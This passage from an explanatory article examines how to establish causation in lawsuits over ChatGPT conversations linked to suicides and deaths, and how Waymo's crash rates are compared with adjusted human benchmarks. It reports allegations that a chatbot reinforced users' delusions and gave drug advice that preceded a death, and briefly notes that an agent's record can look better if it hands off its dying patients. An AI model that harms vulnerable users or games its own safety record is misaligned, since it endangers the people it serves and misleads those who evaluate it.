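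Selective evidence can also mislead people who read the chats. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says the Raines' lawsuit quoted selected portions of the chats that "require more context", and the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals to help is also selective. A single reply might have done more harm than those referrals could undo. The referrals also suggest that the system kept detecting danger while the conversations continued. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that, according to OpenAI's filing, Adam told ChatGPT in the weeks before he died that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. If so, telling him to reach out again may not have helped much.

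Evaluators can judge replies without knowing what happened to the user. OpenAI had clinicians compare answers in 630 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. They found 52% fewer undesired answers from a new version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, though clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the company's mental health tests. The comparison is good evidence that GPT-4o's answers could have been better, which matters to a claim of defective design. But the 52% reduction doesn't show that better answers would have saved half of the users who died, or any particular one.

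### Whether distress drives use or use drives distress

Studies of patients also have trouble establishing the direction of cause. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a Danish psychiatrist, and two colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them, most often by reinforcing delusions. The true number could be much higher, because clinicians seldom ask about chatbots and record only what they find notable. But the 38 could also include patients who were already getting worse and talked to a chatbot about it, much as earlier patients incorporated television or the internet into their delusions. Without a comparison group of equally ill patients who didn't use chatbots, researchers can't tell from the records whether chatbots caused the harm or the patients were already getting worse.

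Surveys of the general public have larger samples but the same weakness. In early 2026, Roy Perlis and colleagues reported on a survey of nearly 21,000 American adults, in which daily users of generative AI had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. They questioned each person only once, so they couldn't tell which came first. A depressed person who can't sleep may well spend the night talking to a chatbot, so existing distress could account for the whole association.

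In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot conversation for four weeks. Participants who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But participants largely chose how much to use it, so the experiment did not settle whether heavier use made people lonelier or lonelier people used it more.

### Designs that could tell

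One improvement is to compare the same people at different times. Suppose users who attempt suicide are four times as likely to do so in a week of heavy chatbot use as in other weeks. Their diagnoses, childhoods and personalities are the same in both kinds of week, so none of those can explain the difference. A divorce could, though, because it might cause both the heavy use and the attempt.

The dates on which OpenAI changes its models can help researchers separate ChatGPT's effect from users' prior vulnerability, because those dates don't depend on anyone's distress. GPT-4o launched on 13 May 2024. The parents of a man who died of an accidental overdose allege that ChatGPT refused to answer his questions about recreational drugs before the launch but answered them afterwards, according to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son*. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in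 February 2026 (Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*), which gives researchers a second date to study.

With invented rates of hospital treatment for self-harm per 100,000 users a month, a comparison might look like this:

| | Before the model change | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users of the old model | 60 | 48 | −12 |
| Light users | 20 | 18 | −2 |

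Before the change, heavy users visited hospital at three times the rate of light users, which may only mean that distressed people talk to chatbots more. The drop after the change is more informative, because if both groups' rates would have fallen by 2 anyway, replacing the model prevented 10 hospital visits per 100,000 heavy users a month. Researchers would have to classify users by how much they used the chatbot before anyone knew of the change, because distress might affect their use afterwards.

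Some people were attached to GPT-4o and may have been upset to lose it, so outcomes could look bad in the weeks just after its retirement even if the new model was safer. OpenAI also introduced parental controls in September 2025 and expanded access to crisis hotlines at around the same time. As with hospital alerts, a study comparing outcomes by date would measure the combined effect of everything that changed in the same period.

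OpenAI could better measure the effect of a safety update by releasing it to randomly chosen users a few weeks or months before the rest. Software companies often release updates gradually already. Because suicide is so rare, an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change would require following about 17 million users in each group for a year. Few medical trials could recruit that many people, but ChatGPT has enough users. WHO says there may be more than 20 attempts for every adult who dies by suicide. If researchers could count attempts, they would need only about 840,000 users in each group.

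Finding out what happened to these users is the hard part. Hospital and death records would have to be matched with accounts, and many users would not want OpenAI to have their medical history. An independent body could match the records and report only group totals. The objection to hiding hospital alerts also applies here, but tests of the chatbot's replies are not strong evidence that an update saves lives.

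### What a plaintiff has to prove

A court has to decide about one death and can't wait for an experiment with millions of users. Negligence and wrongful death claims will probably depend on causation and the facts of each case, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a Minnesota law journal. The article adds that strict product liability claims face another obstacle, since courts have usually treated software as a service rather than a product.

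The basic test, but-for cause, is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that it probably would not have. The comparison depends on the claim, and for a claim that ChatGPT's design was defective, it is with a safer chatbot rather than no chatbot. If a well-designed chatbot would not have prevented a death, the family could therefore lose even if the conversations contributed to it.

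California juries usually decide whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. It must be more than a remote or trivial factor, but it need not be the only one, which helps a plaintiff whose relative was also ill, isolated or grieving. The but-for test usually still applies, because conduct is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The main exception is for two causes that would each have been enough alone, such as two fires that merge and burn down a house.

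OpenAI's point about prior risk can mean two things. One is that Adam Raine would have died without ChatGPT, which would defeat the claim if a jury believed it. The other is that the same conversations would not have harmed a less vulnerable person. That is generally no defence, because a defendant who causes harm is responsible for its full extent, even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. A driver who lightly hits a man with brittle bones has to pay for all the fractures, even though most people would only have been bruised. The plaintiff still has to show that the defendant caused the harm.

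The complaint in a federal suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself describes a delusional world that he "was more than ready to believe", and argues that the deaths would not have occurred without it, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. His readiness to believe doesn't excuse OpenAI if its product turned a harmless delusion into a fatal one, but it does make it harder to show that he wouldn't have become dangerous anyway. In April 2026 a judge allowed the case to continue alongside the state proceedings (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

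Even among people recently discharged from psychiatric hospitals, only about one in 200 dies by suicide within a year. This low rate doesn't by itself prove the plaintiff's case, because the court already knows that the person died. Causation depends on how much the chatbot multiplied the risk. If it raised a user's yearly risk from 0.5% to 0.75%, there is at least a one-in-three chance that a user who died would otherwise have lived. The risk would have to double for that minimum to reach one in two. The transcript may justify a much higher or lower estimate for a particular person.

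Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions such as when the defendant had a duty to protect the person. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI could foresee what its design would do to vulnerable users. If a jury agrees but also accepts that Adam or others were partly at fault, California law lets it divide responsibility and reduce the damages instead of rejecting the claim.

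### A patient who was already likely to die

The more-likely-than-not standard works badly for the sickest patients. Suppose a chatbot gives the same bad advice to two kinds of heart patient, and a court values a death at $1 million:

| | Low-risk patient | High-risk patient |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death with sound advice | 10% | 60% |
| Risk of death with the bad advice | 30% | 80% |
| Extra deaths per 100 patients | 20 | 20 |
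| Chance that a patient who died would otherwise have lived | 67% to 100% | 25% to 50% |
| Damages under the usual standard | $1 million | Nothing |
| Damages for loss of chance | Not needed | $200,000 |

The advice kills at least 20 in every 100 patients of either kind. But 60 in every 100 high-risk patients would have died anyway, so none of their families can show from these figures that the advice more likely than not caused the death. A company whose product harmed only very sick people could avoid paying damages for any of them.

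Loss of chance is a legal doctrine meant to fix this. It treats the patient's chance of survival as the thing the defendant took away. Here the chance fell from 40% to 20%, so the family receives 20% of the full damages:

(0.40 − 0.20) × $1,000,000 = $200,000

A well-known American example is *Herskovits v. Group Health*, which the Washington Supreme Court decided in 1983. A late diagnosis of lung cancer had cut a man's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%. He would probably have died either way, but the court allowed the claim to go ahead.

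The doctrine doesn't match payments to harm exactly. If 80 of 100 high-risk patients die and each family receives $200,000, the company pays $16 million for 20 extra deaths valued at $20 million. The 20 survivors also lost part of their chance of survival, but they normally receive nothing. Critics object that most of the money goes to families whose relatives would have died regardless.

Many American states accept loss of chance in medical malpractice cases, but others reject it. A California appeal court refused to adopt it in *Dumas v. Cooney* in 1991, so the doctrine is unlikely to help the families in the coordinated proceeding. Even a court that accepted it would need to know the chance of survival with and without the defendant's conduct. Cancer doctors can estimate those chances from the records of thousands of earlier patients. For suicides after chatbot conversations, researchers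 would first have to compare users before and after a change of model.

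## Driverless cars: the same adjustment applied to roads instead of patients

Researchers can't yet link chatbot users to death records, but driverless cars leave much better evidence. American companies must report their cars' crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also publishes how many miles its cars drive and where. Evaluators must then estimate how many crashes human drivers would have had in the same conditions. Location and time of day play the same role as a patient's baseline risk, since a car driven at night in a crowded city centre will have more crashes than one driven through a suburb at noon, whether a person or software is driving.

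### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the San Francisco and Atlanta areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts and ratios below follow from its published figures, and the 95% intervals allow only for chance in Waymo's own crashes:

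| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 0.18 (0.15 to 0.21) |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 0.18 (0.15 to 0.23) |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.15) |

The method comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles that sorted crashes into eleven types. In the latest data, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. They injured pedestrians in 7 crashes instead of 93. The improvement was much smaller for rear-end collisions, with 88 injury crashes instead of 169.

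### Building the human benchmark

These ratios are only as accurate as the expected numbers, just as a surgeon's ratio depends on the model behind the expected deaths. Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles on surface streets (roads other than motorways). Matching the city matters a great deal because drivers in Memphis are involved in fatal crashes on surface streets at 8.4 times the rate of drivers in Boston, according to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026).

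The next step allows for where in the city the cars went. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, divide each county into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres and weight the human crash rate in each cell by Waymo's miles there:

benchmark = Σ (Waymo's miles in the cell × human crash rate in the cell) / Waymo's total miles

This is the same calculation as applying the clinicians' death rates to the agent's own patients. It raised the expected crash rate by 10% to 47% in San Francisco, depending on crash severity, and by 12% to 20% in the county around Phoenix. In Los Angeles the change ranged from a 7% fall to a 34% rise.

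Waymo's main figures don't adjust for time of day, because the public mileage data are annual averages. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used detailed traffic counts to make that adjustment for 127 million miles. Human drivers crash at two to six times their average rate between midnight and 4 a.m., and the overnight share of Waymo's driving is about four times that of human driving. Matching the human benchmark to Waymo's driving by place, hour and day raised the benchmark crash rate by 41% to 71%. Compared with that benchmark, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes (interval 77% to 88%), 86% fewer airbag crashes (80% to 93%) and 90% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury (78% to 100%). Without the adjustment, the ratio of Waymo's injury crash rate to the benchmark would rise from 0.18 to at most 0.31, so Waymo would still have fewer injury crashes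 than human drivers.

People also fail to report many crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without that correction, the injury ratio in the table would be 0.26 instead of 0.18. The 32% figure is a national estimate, and reporting may differ from city to city.

For crashes that only damage property, the correction would be too large and uncertain to rely on. Waymo's page gives the unreported share as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, which would mean multiplying the human rate by either 2.5 or 3.3. Serious injuries and airbag deployments are better outcomes to compare because police and Waymo both record them fairly reliably. Waymo applies no correction to either, so any human crashes missing from those records make its cars look worse relative to human drivers than they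 are.

The units have to match too. The average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing the number of Waymo cars in crashes with the number of human crashes, rather than the number of human-driven vehicles in them, would make Waymo look nearly twice as dangerous as it is.

### How road type can reverse the verdict

Across 50 American urban areas, Waymo's researchers found that the fatal crash rate on surface streets was 2.3 times the rate on motorways. Suppose that injury crashes follow the same pattern, with 2.3 per million miles on city streets and 1 on motorways, and that people do half of their driving on each. Their overall rate is then 1.65. A robotaxi fleet drives only on city streets, and a driver-assistance system does 90% of its miles on motorways:

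| | Robotaxis | Driver-assistance system |
|---|---|---|
| Miles on city streets | 100 million | 10 million |
| Miles on motorways | 0 | 90 million |
| Injury crashes | 200 | 136 |
| Expected at the overall human rate | 165 | 165 |
| Ratio | 1.21 | 0.82 |
| Expected at human rates on the same roads | 230 | 113 |
| Ratio | 0.87 | 1.20 |

Comparing crash rates without accounting for road type makes the robotaxis look dangerous because of their city miles and the driver-assistance system look safe because of its motorway miles. A carmaker makes this mistake when it advertises the crash rate of a driver-assistance system next to the rate for all driving.

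IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that driver-assistance systems need a person who stays alert and ready to take over. A low crash rate for these systems therefore partly reflects accidents that the person prevented. The software's record also improves if the driver grabs the wheel a second before impact and the company attributes the crash to the driver, just as a medical agent's record improves if it hands over its dying patients.

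Road type will also matter more as Waymo expands onto motorways. Its crash rate per mile would then fall even if its cars drove no better, so a fair comparison would need a benchmark that changed with the mix of roads. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides separate motorway benchmarks for this purpose.

### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, tested Waymo's claim without using Waymo's corrections. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' reports of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether "a reasonable person" would have reported each crash to the police.

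The result depended on which reports were counted. After the researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't really crashes on public roads, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reports over about 50 million miles. That is 7.4 per million miles, almost twice the rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes for human drivers. But until June 2025 companies had to report practically any contact, and the researchers judged that people would have reported, or might have reported, only 64 of the 372. Counting only those 64 gives a rate of 1.28, which is 0.32 times the human rate (interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32), very close to Waymo's own figure.

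Judging reports this way is subjective, and 39 of the 64 were only "maybe" cases. Teoh and colleagues included them, although leaving them out would have lowered the ratio to about 0.12, a result more favourable to Waymo.

The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on only two crashes. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent reporting might explain the San Francisco figure, and the data support this. Injury crashes made up 53% of the recorded human crashes there, compared with 29% in Phoenix, so many minor crashes are probably missing from the San Francisco records. Chen and colleagues note that some Californian police agencies record few or no crashes without injuries.

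Two reasonable benchmarks for San Francisco also differ widely. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Without the correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's figure falls to 4.6. Much of the remaining gap is probably because the IIHS figure covers a wider region that includes Oakland and isn't weighted towards the busy streets where Waymo drives. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo's latest rate of 0.67 would be about half the rate for human drivers.

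### Crashes that someone else caused

Teoh and colleagues thought Waymo's car was, or might have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions* made a similar argument from earlier data. Counting only those 10 crashes would cut Waymo's rate to 0.2 per million miles, a twentieth of the human rate. But the human rate includes drivers who were hit by someone else. If half the drivers it counts were blameless, the fair comparison would be with a human rate of 2.03, and Waymo's rate would be a tenth of that.

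Waymo counts every crash regardless of fault because it considers fault a legal question. A better reason is that a robotaxi that braked hard unnecessarily would often be hit from behind but seldom blamed, so the problem would show up only in a count of all crashes. In the IIHS data, other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars at 0.6 times the human rate (interval 0.35 to 1.03), so there is no sign of this so far. Waymo's cars ran into the back of others at 0.09 times the human rate (0.02 to 0.37). Counting every crash also gives a car credit for avoiding other people's mistakes.

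The drawback is that some crashes would happen to any driver. Waymo's car was standing still in 28 of the 64 crashes. Unavoidable crashes pull the ratio towards 1, which can hide part of a benefit or part of a harm. Separating crashes by type helps show which one is hidden.

Even Waymo's count of all crashes leaves out those in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't list untouched vehicles either. If a stalled robotaxi made two other cars collide, the count would not include that crash.

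Fault is also a poor guide to harm in a single crash. In 2023, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which dragged the pedestrian and probably made the injuries worse. Cruise's car didn't start the accident. The harm it did is the difference between the pedestrian's actual injuries and those the first impact would have caused if the car had stopped and stayed where it was.

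Engineers can sometimes estimate such a difference by replaying a crash in simulation with another driver. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on assumptions about how everyone else would have reacted, but nobody can replay a patient's illness in comparable detail.

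### Criticism and replies

Streetsblog USA objected that human drivers are far too low a standard. Teoh and colleagues agree that outperforming them doesn't make a car "safe", because those drivers include people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Waymo answers that a comparison with all drivers measures the effect of its cars on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites an insurance study covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. As with medical AI, the disagreement is partly about what to compare the system with. Ordinary drivers are the right comparison for estimating whether robotaxis have reduced injuries, but a regulator could reasonably set a higher standard.

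Another objection is that an empty car has nobody inside to hurt. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 33 involved a Waymo with people aboard, and 15 of those caused an injury or had an unknown outcome, compared with 6 of the 31 involving an empty Waymo. If the empty cars' crashes had turned out like the others, Waymo's rate of such crashes would have been about a third of the human rate instead of a quarter. So empty cars explain some of the advantage but not most of it. Waymo adds that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes did.

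Nobody can yet say much about deaths. The IIHS data contain no fatal crash involving a driverless car, but average human drivers would be expected to have only 1.1 fatal crashes over Waymo's 50 million miles, with about a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo also says it needs more miles before it can compare fatal crashes separately.

These results also don't apply to other companies. Cruise's driverless cars had 41 crashes that people would or might have reported, but Cruise didn't publish its mileage, so outsiders can't calculate a rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company by comparing the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage. Its results point the same way as the studies of Waymo's crash rates. However, the mix can't show whether a fleet crashes more often than human drivers, because a fleet with twice their rate of every crash type would have the same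 mix.

### What other drivers reveal about a road

Evaluators can measure baseline risk more directly for roads than for patients. Thousands of people drive through the same junction every day, and their crashes show how dangerous it is for human drivers. A patient's illness has no such record, so evaluators have to rely on other patients, who may differ in unrecorded ways. An AI agent's mistakes can also change the measurements of how sick its patients are, whereas a Waymo car doesn't affect last year's crash rate among human drivers.

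The adjustment could still miss some selection if Waymo's cars drive on the easier streets within a cell or stay off the road in bad weather, much as Utah's prescription software handles only the easier patients. But human drivers would match Waymo's injury rate only if their true risk on its routes were less than a fifth of what the benchmark predicts. The E-value for a ratio of 0.18 is above 10, compared with below 2 for the vasopressin and TREWS studies. Few AI systems in hospitals could have an effect that large, because most of their patients would survive anyway and many of those who die could not have been saved.
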